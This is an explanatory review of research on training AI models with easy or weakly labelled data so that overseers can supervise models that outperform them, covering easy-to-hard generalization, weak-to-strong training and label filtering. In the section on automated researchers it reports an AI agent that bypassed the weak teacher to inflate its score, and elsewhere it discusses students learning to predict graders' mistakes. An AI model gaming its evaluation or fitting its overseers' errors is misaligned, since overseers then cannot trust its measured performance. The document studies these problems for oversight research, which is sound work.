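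For the second case, they gave both kinds of training set the same number of questions and mislabelled the hard ones twice as often. On MMLU-STEM-5, easy labels became the better choice when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The formula for yes/no labels may explain this threshold. At those error rates, an easy label is worth 0.64 of a clean one and a hard label 0.36, so doubling the error rate has nearly the same effect as doubling the price of hard labels. At 2% and 4%, the labels would be worth 0.92 and 0.85, and a small transfer gap could outweigh the difference. The questions had four options, so the formula fits them only roughly.

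Error rates of 10% and 20% are realistic. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly, and at most 72% of the hard graduate-level science questions in a test called GPQA. Their evidence for the doubled price is weaker. They note that MMLU-STEM-5 contains 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, which shows that hard questions are scarcer but not how much they cost. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024), a summary for general readers, Hase calls such differences in price and noise common. A factor of two would be far too low for the mathematicians, since a research grade costs them about twenty times as much as a textbook grade.

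The simulation probably overstates the value of hard labels in another way too, because its errors are random, while experts' real mistakes on hard questions are likely to be partly systematic.

### Why ten examples can be enough

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so these results support the idea that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has. This would also explain why earlier research on training neural networks with easy examples was less encouraging, since those networks had learned much less beforehand.

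Hase and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. A language model has read correct and incorrect statements and may represent the difference internally. If a few correctly answered questions lead the model to rely on that representation, it should do the same on any question whose answer it knows, whatever the subject or difficulty. Researchers have looked for such representations directly by training truth probes on easy statements.

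The examples appear to do more than show the model the expected format, such as picking one of four letters. Hase and colleagues tested this with prompts full of trivial questions in the same format, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. If only the format mattered, these prompts should have worked as well as any others. Instead, accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples in the prompt, which also shows that elicitation depends partly on difficulty. In one of these tests, on StrategyQA without worked reasoning, hard examples gave Llama-2-70b no benefit.

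*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions that distinguish elicitation from teaching. These may eventually give overseers a better way to tell the two apart than guessing from the number of training examples.

The elicitation account makes contamination a serious worry. Contamination means that test questions, perhaps with their answers, were already in the model's pretraining data. If Llama-2-70b had memorised the answers to some college questions, examples of any difficulty might prompt it to recite them, and the SGR would be near 100% without any generalisation. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out for any of their question sets, and they found signs that Qwen-72b, which they also tested, had trained on StrategyQA data with worked reasoning. They recommend repeating the experiments on private questions, or on questions written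 after a model's pretraining data was collected. Kordi and colleagues' results have the same problem.

The hard questions in these experiments also differ from the ones an overseer worries about most, because researchers can only calculate a model's accuracy on questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues say that they could not have labelled all these questions themselves, but other people had already labelled them reliably. They warn that their results may not extend to questions where almost no human effort would produce accurate labels, such as unsolved scientific ones. More recent stress tests give some reason for caution. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three realistic difficulties for methods meant to work beyond human supervision, including easy-to-hard generalization. No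 technique they tried did reliably well on all three.

### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues suspected that human judgments of difficulty had made earlier results less clear, because a question can be hard for people and easy for a language model, or the reverse. They therefore measured difficulty by what models get wrong.

The data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that recorded how thousands of models answered standard test questions. The main analysis uses six question sets, each answered by between 4,354 and 5,870 models. The sets are ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), the hardest problems from the mathematics set MATH, and two sets of reasoning problems, BBH and MuSR.

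To turn the answers into difficulty scores, they used the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analysing tests taken by people. It gives model *j* an ability $\theta_j$ and question *i* a difficulty $\beta_i$, and assumes that

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

This is the same curve that reward models use for comparisons, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two scores. A program then estimates all the abilities and difficulties together to fit the observed right and wrong answers. When every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty should give nearly the same order as ranking them by how many models got each one right. The hardest tenth is then roughly the tenth that the fewest models answered correctly.

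When Kordi and colleagues repeated the estimates with a random quarter of the models, they got almost the same difficulty ranking. More elaborate formulas that allow for guessing and similar effects did worse. One of them gave mid-scale difficulty scores to questions that no model had answered correctly. The researchers also checked whether the hardest questions were simply mislabelled. They found five wrong labels in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, less than 4% of those questions.

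They then sorted each set into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy on each with its accuracy before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The gains were mostly in difficulty bins close to the training bin. For Qwen2.5 14B on MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the scale. As the gap between training and test difficulty grew, models often did worse than they had without the training. This happened in both directions. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions. Results also varied by question set. Fine-tuning on any ARC bin had almost no effect. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalised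 moderately well across difficulties, but the Llama models mostly didn't.

### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

Kordi and colleagues found that people and models mostly don't agree about difficulty, so it matters which of them measures it. They compared their model-based scores with human measures using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Most of the correlations were below 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. Neither measure was consistent across datasets, since the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 on MATH and answer length had one of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. Hase and colleagues had found something similar on ARC, where the correlations between their model-based measure and human measures were all 0.14 or lower.

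Two ARC questions illustrate the disagreement. A third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It ranked in the hardest tenth of ARC, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of dams ranked in the easiest tenth.

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, report much closer agreement. They asked people which of two questions was harder and compared the majority view with difficulty scores estimated from models. The two matched for 94% of pairs from GSM8K, 74% from ARC and 73% from Winogrande, a test of common sense. Guessing would give 50% on each. One reason for the difference is that Ding and colleagues asked people directly, whereas grade level and answer length are only crude measures of what people find hard. Another is that, according to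 Kordi and colleagues, the *Easy2Hard-Bench* scores came from a subset of models chosen because their rankings best matched people's. If so, that selection explains some of the agreement. The survey was also small, with 50 participants, many of whom had trouble ranking the ARC and Winogrande pairs.

Human and model difficulty also partly agree outside mathematics and science. On the word puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models' success correlated with human difficulty at 0.28 to 0.42. On Dutch word puzzles, *The Shared Word* (2026) finds that models generally did better on items that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 items that people got wrong in all three attempts. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers' scores fell gradually from beginner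 to expert questions, while models stayed close to chance at every level on topics unfamiliar to them. This fits the idea that which questions are hard for a model depends largely on what its pretraining data covered.

The two kinds of difficulty are therefore somewhat related, but an overseer can't substitute one for the other. Human difficulty determines how much a label costs and how often it is wrong, while model difficulty indicates what the model still has to learn. An overseer can take advantage of the imperfect match, because some tasks are cheap to label but still hard for the model. For example, a teacher could label the question about the rolling ball in seconds, but two 70-billion-parameter models got it wrong.

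Identifying easy tasks takes some care. A model can't necessarily sort questions by how difficult humans find them. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested this with questions from a large reading and writing exam. All the models had trouble recognising the hard questions, and the more capable GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Difficulty scores based on one model's own attempts are also noisy. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that difficulty labels based on 8 to 16 attempts per problem agreed with one another only 63% to 73% of the time, and estimated that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts. Averaging over thousands of models avoids this noise, but the average may not describe the model the overseer is training.

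### Which claims can both be true

Hase and colleagues ask whether training on easy questions works as well as training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues ask whether it works better than no training. Easy training can do nearly as well as hard training and still be worse than no training. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions right with no training, 59% after training on easy questions and 59.5% after training on hard ones. The SGR would be (59 − 60)/(59.5 − 60) = 200%, which is meaningless because hard training did not help either.

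So labels for tasks people find easy can be nearly as useful as labels for tasks people find hard, even though fine-tuning on a narrow band of model-measured difficulty often adds nothing at a distant band. Kordi and colleagues present their results as a direct challenge to the claim that easy training can recover performance on hard tasks, but their experiment can't fully support this. To find the SGR for the hardest bin, they would need the accuracy of a model trained on other questions from that bin. They left out results where the training and test bins were the same, because the questions were identical, so the nearest substitute is training on the second-hardest bin. Their results do indicate a transfer gap, since gains were usually larger for neighbouring bins, and they note that this agrees with the decline Hase and colleagues saw with third-grade questions.

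The choice of baseline doesn't fully explain the difference, because in the experiments by Hase and colleagues easy examples generally did improve on no training. The state of the model before training probably matters too. Llama-2-70b was a base model, and with no examples it answered only 4.8% of GSM8K problems correctly. Eight worked examples of mixed difficulty raised this to 56.2%, and most of that gain must have come from eliciting knowledge the model already had. The models in the later experiment were instruction-tuned, so their developers had already trained them to answer questions helpfully. If easy labels work by eliciting knowledge, they should add little when instruction tuning has already elicited it. But this can't fully explain the difference either, since Hase and colleagues report similar results for a version of Llama-2-70b trained with human feedback.

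The training methods also differed, and some can harm a model more than others. Examples in a prompt leave the parameters unchanged. QLoRA made about a dozen small updates. Kordi and colleagues adjusted every parameter and went through each bin five times, or about 70 updates for ARC and 750 for MMLU-Pro. That is enough to change how a model writes as well as what it knows. They found that fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model significantly worse, so they had to use correct solutions written by models instead. Some of the drops below the untrained baseline on other sets may also come from the style of the training answers and have little to do with difficulty.

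*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) supports the idea that the training method matters. It trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger, harder ones. Every method produced some improvement on the harder problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning generalised best. The problems were artificial, with a single adjustable measure of size, so comparing easy and hard problems is cleaner here than comparing school grades, but the results are further from most real work.

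Kordi and colleagues suggest that training on easy and hard sets gives similar results because human measures of difficulty fail to separate what is easy for models from what is hard for them. If a set that is "hard" for people contains many questions that are easy for models, and vice versa, then training on either set exposes a model to much the same mixture. This probably accounts for some of the high SGR values, especially on ARC. It would still be good news for an overseer who pays people to write labels, because the labels that people find easy to supply would already cover a fair range of what the model finds hard.

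The *Easy2Hard-Bench* experiments suggest that the width of the difficulty bands also matters. Ding and colleagues split training questions into seven difficulty bins, fine-tuned a model on each, and compared each model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions, a third baseline besides no training and hard training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo for mathematics and a version of GPT-2 already trained on chess games for chess puzzles. The best results again came where training and test difficulty were similar, a pattern they call a "generalization ridge", though it extended further for chess. One of the mathematics sets came from competitions such as the AMC, and its difficulty scores were based on how many students had solved each problem. The ridge therefore also appears when difficulty is based on human performance, so the switch to model difficulty can't be the only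 reason Kordi and colleagues found one.

The same experiments give a reason to doubt that training on hard data is a good standard for comparison. On both mathematics sets, models trained on the harder bins generalised much worse than models trained on a random mixture. Hase and colleagues treat the model trained on hard data as an upper limit. If training on hard data works poorly, a model trained on easy data can match that limit without performing very well.

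The SGR can also fall to nothing. *Chart-RL* (2026) reports accuracy for all three conditions, with a model that learned by reinforcement learning to answer questions about charts:

| | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No training | about 35.2 | about 36.4 |
| Easy tasks only | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| Hard tasks only | 41.1 | 40.6 |

The untrained scores can be calculated from the percentage changes in the paper. Training on easy tasks gave slightly lower scores than no training, while training on hard tasks added four to six points, so the SGR is slightly below zero on both benchmarks. The model soon had little left to learn from the easy tasks, because its accuracy on them levelled off at about 90%. Its accuracy on the hard tasks started at 20% and kept improving.

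*POPE* (2026) also finds little transfer in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a model on 256 hard mathematics problems, with or without 256 easy ones. Adding the easy problems sped up progress at first, but the model then levelled off and solved fewer of the hard problems within 32 attempts than a model trained on the hard ones alone. The reward depends on the model finding a correct solution by itself, and practice on arbitrary easy problems evidently did not teach it how to search for solutions to the hard ones.

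Training on easy problems works better when the skill is the same at every level of difficulty. *Exploring and Exploiting the Inherent Efficiency within Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models to reason more briefly, using either the three easiest of MATH's five levels or harder data. The two groups were almost equally accurate on both easy and hard tests, and the models trained on easy problems wrote shorter reasoning. A model can practise brevity on problems of any difficulty. The same may be true of answering truthfully from existing knowledge, which would explain the success of ten third-grade questions. It might also be true of recognising a good solution, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* relies on this when it trains graders on easy tasks.

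Training on textbook grades may therefore get a model to apply a careful referee's standards without helping it find research proofs it couldn't find before. The mathematicians could also spread their effort over several levels of difficulty. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models on very easy, very hard, or varied mathematics, with a teacher model supervising each student's own attempts. Training on either extreme could help, but the varied collection generally produced the better student.

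## Training on hard tasks with a weaker supervisor's labels

The mathematicians could instead grade research proofs, accepting that some grades will be wrong, and hope for weak-to-strong generalization, in which the model (the student) becomes more accurate than its supervisor (the teacher).

### How a student can surpass its teacher

Suppose a referee scores each proof at its true quality, plus half a point if he likes the citation style and minus half a point if he doesn't, so his squared error is always 0.25. He likes the style half the time, regardless of the proof's quality. A student model then trains on a very large number of his scores. If it represents a proof's quality internally but not its citation style, the closest it can get to his scores is the true quality, so it has no error. If it also represents citation style, it can match his scores exactly, which gives it the same squared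 error of 0.25.

The student gains when it already represents the right answer and the teacher's errors are harder for it to fit than the truth. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this. Let w be the teacher's scoring function, t the true one, and V the set of functions the student can learn. Training gives the student the function s in V that is closest to w. If d is the average squared difference between two functions, then

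$$d(s,t) \le d(w,t) - d(s,w)$$

The student's error is therefore smaller than the teacher's by at least the misfit, d(s,w), which is how much the student still disagrees with the teacher after training. In the example, the misfit is 0.25 for the student that can't represent citation style and zero for the one that can.

The proof is geometric. The set V contains the truth, and s is the point of V nearest to the teacher. If V is convex, meaning any mixture of two functions in V is also in V, then the lines from s to the teacher and from s to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the teacher to s plus the squared distance from s to the truth.

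The theorem assumes numerical scores with squared error, a student that can represent the truth exactly, a convex V, and enough labels to find the best fit. Convexity holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of a fixed representation, but fine-tuning often changes every parameter. A second theorem allows for a limited number of labels and a truth that lies a small distance ε outside V. It adds an error term on the order of √ε, so an ε of 0.01 could add something like 0.1 to the error and cancel a modest gain. In the paper's experiments, the student's gain matched the misfit closely.

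An overseer can measure the misfit without knowing any right answers, but the misfit indicates improvement only if the student can represent the truth. A student that knows no topology will disagree with a topologist's grades because of its own mistakes.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error. It also lists rival explanations, including one that the most useful training examples contain both an easy and a hard pattern, presumably because the teacher can label them correctly from the easy pattern while the student learns the hard one.

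### GPT-4 with a much weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of research with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

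Their measure of success is the Performance Gap Recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{Student} - \text{Teacher}}{\text{Ceiling} - \text{Teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the student model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. In a side experiment on photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A much newer vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so the PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or 42%.

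The main experiments covered three kinds of task. In the first, the model had to answer yes/no questions converted from 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. In the second, it had to find the best first move in a chess puzzle. In the third, it had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, using OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models.

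| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Burns and colleagues found that models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always did better than the weaker model. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language questions. The method worked worst on the preference task, which is the closest to what an overseer would do with such labels. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models much more capable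 than people.

Two other methods narrowed the gap on particular tasks. In chess, the first method trained a slightly larger model on the teacher's labels, then had that model label new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the teacher's labels, but it helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences. The second method, used for preferences, first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without any indication of which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, perhaps because it made the relevant features more prominent inside the model.

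Their results may be too optimistic for human overseers in two ways. First, much of what the students needed to know was probably in their pretraining text, written by people who understood it, but nobody has written down the answers to tasks beyond human ability. The photograph experiment partly addresses this, because the student had never seen a classification label in pretraining. Second, a model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting a human overseer's mistakes, whereas the students had no particular reason to be good at predicting a small model's.

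### When the student copies the mistakes

A student with enough capacity to match its teacher and an unlimited supply of the teacher's labels will eventually reproduce them all, errors included, and the PGR will be zero. In the OpenAI experiments, when the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of its first pass through the training data. The student was still getting better at predicting the labels, but partly by learning the teacher's mistakes.

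Stopping at the right moment would therefore help. On language questions, stopping when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. That PGR was also 10 points higher than the one from stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels peaked on held-out questions. On the preference task, stopping at the true accuracy peak gained about five points. But finding that peak requires correct labels for hard tasks, which the overseer lacks. A small set might be enough, and would be a good use for a few expensive, carefully checked grades.

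Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suspect that a smaller model's errors are hard for a larger pretrained model to fit, at least from limited data. They simulated several kinds of errors to find out what happens when the errors are easier to fit.

In one simulation with science questions, the teacher and the student were both linear probes of the same model. The teacher used only some of the model's internal numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could imitate the teacher perfectly. When trained on the teacher's labels, the student was barely more accurate than the teacher. When trained instead on correct labels that had been flipped at random until they were no more accurate than the teacher's, it became much more accurate than its labels. In a third test,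 random flips were added to the labels of a teacher that used 300 of the numbers. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

Other experiments flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest ones, or those that a model trained on correct labels was most or least sure of. The PGR varied widely even though the error rate was the same each time. Students picked up the mistakes on long questions especially fast because length is an easy pattern to learn.

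In the most worrying simulation, each question included the teacher's verdict, as a sentence stating that the answer was correct or incorrect, and then asked for the student's opinion. The student could predict every label by repeating the verdict, and the average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. This is an extreme case, but a model that can predict what its human graders will think is in a similar position. The mathematicians should therefore worry more about whether the model can tell which proofs they will misgrade than about how often they misgrade them.

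Burns and colleagues tried to discourage copying with an extra term in the training loss, which they call a confidence loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard loss. The student's prediction is $f$, the teacher's label is $f_w$, and $\hat{f}$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. The student in effect trains on a blend of $f_w$ and $\hat{f}$, with α as the weight on $\hat{f}$. Suppose the teacher gives a 90% probability of yes, the student's prediction rounds to no, and α is 0.75, the value for the largest students. The target is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or 22.5%, so training pushes the student towards no unless its probability of yes is already 22.5% or lower.

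This method raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher supervised the largest student. It slightly hurt smaller students, and it did little when the question included the teacher's answer (a PGR of 4.6%, with a wide margin of error). It also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be yes, so it suits questions with only a few possible answers. The method trusts the student over the teacher, which is sensible only if the student's initial answers are good.

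Later attempts to reproduce or improve on this have had mixed results. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tried the confidence loss and two other modified losses and found none of them convincingly better than ordinary training. It also had students relabel their own training data twice, without consistent gains. It noted that after many rounds a student might converge on whatever pattern is most prominent to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

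More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for better methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the results for a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 23% on chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after 800 combined hours. Their best method also reached 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

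The agents received a PGR score for every idea they tried, and calculating that score requires knowing the correct answers. An overseer whose tasks have no known answers could not run this search on them, and would have to hope that a method found on other tasks carried over. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entry, but it shows that a high PGR doesn't prove that the student learned much from the teacher's labels.

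### Weak labels and easy labels for the same chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues report in an appendix that they also trained the same family of models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels. This allows a rough comparison of the overseer's two options on one task. Lichess, the website the puzzles come from, gives each one an Elo rating based on how well players of different strengths do on it. The researchers trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff that they varied from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated 2000 or more as hard. Most training sets had 50,000 puzzles, the same number as in the weak-label experiments.

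On test puzzles of all ratings taken together, models trained on easy puzzles did better than the same models with no puzzle training, even with the cutoff at 800. On hard puzzles, they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse. The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well beyond the training range, but the trained models did worse on the hardest ones. This pattern generally held across model sizes.

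The results with weak labels depended much more on model size. A student could recover over 40% of the gap if its teacher was not much smaller, but some students with much weaker teachers did worse than they would have with no puzzle training. Their PGR could still be positive because it measures improvement over the teacher, not over the student before puzzle training. Larger models were more accurate before puzzle training, so they had more accuracy to lose from bad labels.

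When the student was large and the teacher far weaker, easy puzzles with correct labels were the safer choice on average. But they did not help with hard puzzles, and it isn't clear that weak labels would have either, because the weak-label results combine puzzles of all ratings. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, all between players rated at least 1800, so training on easy puzzles may have elicited little more ability and taught them little about hard positions.

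On language questions, the effect of easy training depended on how the researchers measured difficulty. This anticipates the later disagreement between Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues. When the researchers rated each question by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, adding harder questions to the training set generally raised accuracy, with every label correct and the number of questions held fixed. Small models got worse once the questions became too hard for them to fit, while large models often did well with only easy ones. When GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty instead, training on the easiest 30% carried over very well to harder ones in preliminary tests. The researchers warn that noise in GPT-4's rankings may have made this result look better than it should, since a noisy ranking puts some hard questions in the easy set.

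### Choosing which weak labels to keep

The overseer could also grade hard tasks and discard the grades most likely to be wrong. This tends to discard the hardest tasks, which moves the training set partway back towards easy tasks with reliable labels. Suppose the mathematicians grade 500 routine proofs with 95% accuracy and 500 research proofs with 60% accuracy. A perfect filter would keep the 475 routine and 300 research proofs with correct grades, so the share of research proofs would fall from 50% to 39%. A filter that kept only the most confident grades would probably remove many more research proofs.

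Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5 to 20% of labels that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very bad, about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. At that point, the cleaner labels may no longer have made up for the lost examples, but the researchers didn't test whether losing hard examples in particular was the reason.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, developed a better filter, which uses the numbers in the teacher's last layer as it finishes its answer rather than the teacher's confidence. They train a small neural network on questions with known answers to predict from these numbers whether the teacher's answer is right. The network then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring answers. For general knowledge, they trained the filter on MMLU and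 applied it to five other multiple-choice sets. For mathematics, they trained it on MATH, applied it to the harder Omni-MATH collection, and tested the students on AIME, a difficult American school competition. For chess, the filter's training puzzles and the new ones came from the same collection.

These are some of the students' accuracies, in per cent:

| Task and student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
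|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In the first row, the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. PGR measures improvement from the teacher's score, which was 43.1%, so a student trained on random weak labels has a PGR of 83%. But the same student would have a PGR of 81% with no training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student's score. By that measure, random weak labels recovered 12% of the benefit of correct labels, and filtered labels recovered 96%.

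The gains were smaller in mathematics, where students trained by reinforcement learning on random weak labels already recovered most of the benefit. Wrong rewards can do surprisingly little harm in reinforcement learning. In chess, the untrained students scored zero, so part of the gain from any labels probably came from learning the answer format, which bad moves teach as well as good ones.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues did measure whether the filter favours easy examples, and found that it does. The chess puzzles it kept had lower ratings on average than a random selection, and the mathematics problems showed a similar shift. To see how much this mattered, they drew puzzles at random but with the same spread of ratings as the filtered ones, and trained on the teacher's labels for those. They also replaced the teacher's labels on the filtered puzzles with correct ones. Accuracies are again in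 per cent:

| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Matched ratings, weak labels | Filtered puzzles, weak labels | Filtered puzzles, correct labels | Random puzzles, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

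Easier puzzles account for most of the filter's benefit for the smallest student and about a third of it for the 4B student. For the two largest students, matching the ratings made results slightly worse. Cleaner labels explain some of the rest, since about 95% of the filtered labels were correct. The choice of puzzles must also have mattered, because even with correct labels throughout, the 14B student did 3.7 points better when trained on filtered puzzles than on random ones. The 4B and 8B students did about a point worse in the same comparison.

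Ratings may understate how far the filter shifts training towards easy puzzles, because they measure difficulty for people. The teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, so a filter that gets 95% correct labels from it is almost certainly selecting puzzles that are easy for it. These accuracies also average over puzzles of all ratings, which could hide a loss on the hardest ones. The mathematics results are more reassuring about hard problems. The teacher there solved fewer than 5% of AIME problems, but students trained on its filtered answers still gained about 90% as much on that test as students trained on correct labels.

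The method can also be used in a chain, where each filtered student teaches the next larger one. In chess, the 14B student reached 48.2% this way, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

The filter needs reliable labels, and it works poorly if the format changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. It ranked a correct chess move above an incorrect one 76% of the time with 100 labelled puzzles, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. But an overseer with 50,000 correct labels for the target task could train the student on them directly. The filter is more useful when the correct labels are for easier tasks. The mathematicians could grade textbook proofs reliably, use those grades to train a filter, and apply it to a weaker model's verdicts on research proofs. This would combine the two options, but it depends on signs of a wrong verdict looking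 the same in both kinds of proof.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) filters labels for individual reasoning steps. The steps come from answers to questions about how reducing one gene's activity affects another, and biologists can't check millions of them by hand. Instead, several AI labellers judged each step. Some read the step, and others tried to finish the reasoning from that point to see whether they reached the right answer. The researchers used the majority verdict as the label, then sorted the steps by whether the labellers agreed about the step itself and whether they agreed about the 20 most similar steps.

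They then trained reward models on different groups of steps and used each to pick the best of eight answers. The table below gives F1 scores for a cell type absent from the training data. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed effects and false alarms.

| Labellers agree on the step | Labellers agree on similar steps | Trained on this group alone | Trained on this group and the first |
|---|---|---|---|
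| Yes | Yes | 63.4 | – |
| Yes | No | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| No | Yes | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| No | No | 52.4 | 64.2 |

Training on every label from all 351,000 worked answers gave 64.0, so the first group alone did nearly as well with about 62% of the step labels. A selection of 100,000 answers reached about 64.5. Both selections reduced the amount of training but not the labelling, because the labellers had to judge every step before the researchers could sort them. The labellers also had the correct final answers, which made their task much easier than judging a research proof whose outcome nobody knows.

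Chan and colleagues recognise that selecting for agreement favours easy material. They observe that steps in the first group dominate the easy examples, often because agreement about them is trivial, and that the last group mixes bad labels with steps that are merely hard. They therefore try to select equal shares of all four groups. They treat disagreement as a sign of difficulty but don't measure difficulty separately, so the size of the shift towards easy steps is unknown.

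Their results do suggest that some doubtful labels are worth keeping. On a different task, linking genetic variants to diseases, adding the last group to the first raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.5% with one measure of similarity between steps and from 79.0% to 86.2% with another. The test was small, but the gain would make sense if the majority had correctly judged some hard steps that the labellers disagreed about.

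## Flawed solutions to whole problems or correct solutions to their parts

An overseer can also create easy tasks by splitting up hard ones. Instead of grading, the mathematicians could write whole research proofs, many with errors, or correct proofs of single lemmas taken from them. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compared these two kinds of training data using mathematics problems with known answers. Training on whole solutions worked better, even when nine in ten of them ended in the wrong answer. This result depends heavily on what was wrong with those solutions.

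### How the two training sets were built

He et al. started from public collections of problems with worked solutions. More than half of the problems they used were Chinese school exercises, and most of the rest were synthetic variations on competition problems. GPT-4o-mini split each problem into two or three subtasks and took each subtask's solution from the full solution. It then discarded subtasks that lacked necessary information, required fewer than three steps, or nearly repeated the whole problem.

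One of the problems asks for which values of m the equation x² + (m − 1)x + 1 = 0 has a solution between 0 and 2. One of its subtasks asks when the equation has any real solutions, and another asks when the left-hand side is non-negative at x = 2. Both are straightforward, but neither requires working out how to combine such conditions, which is the hard part of the original problem.

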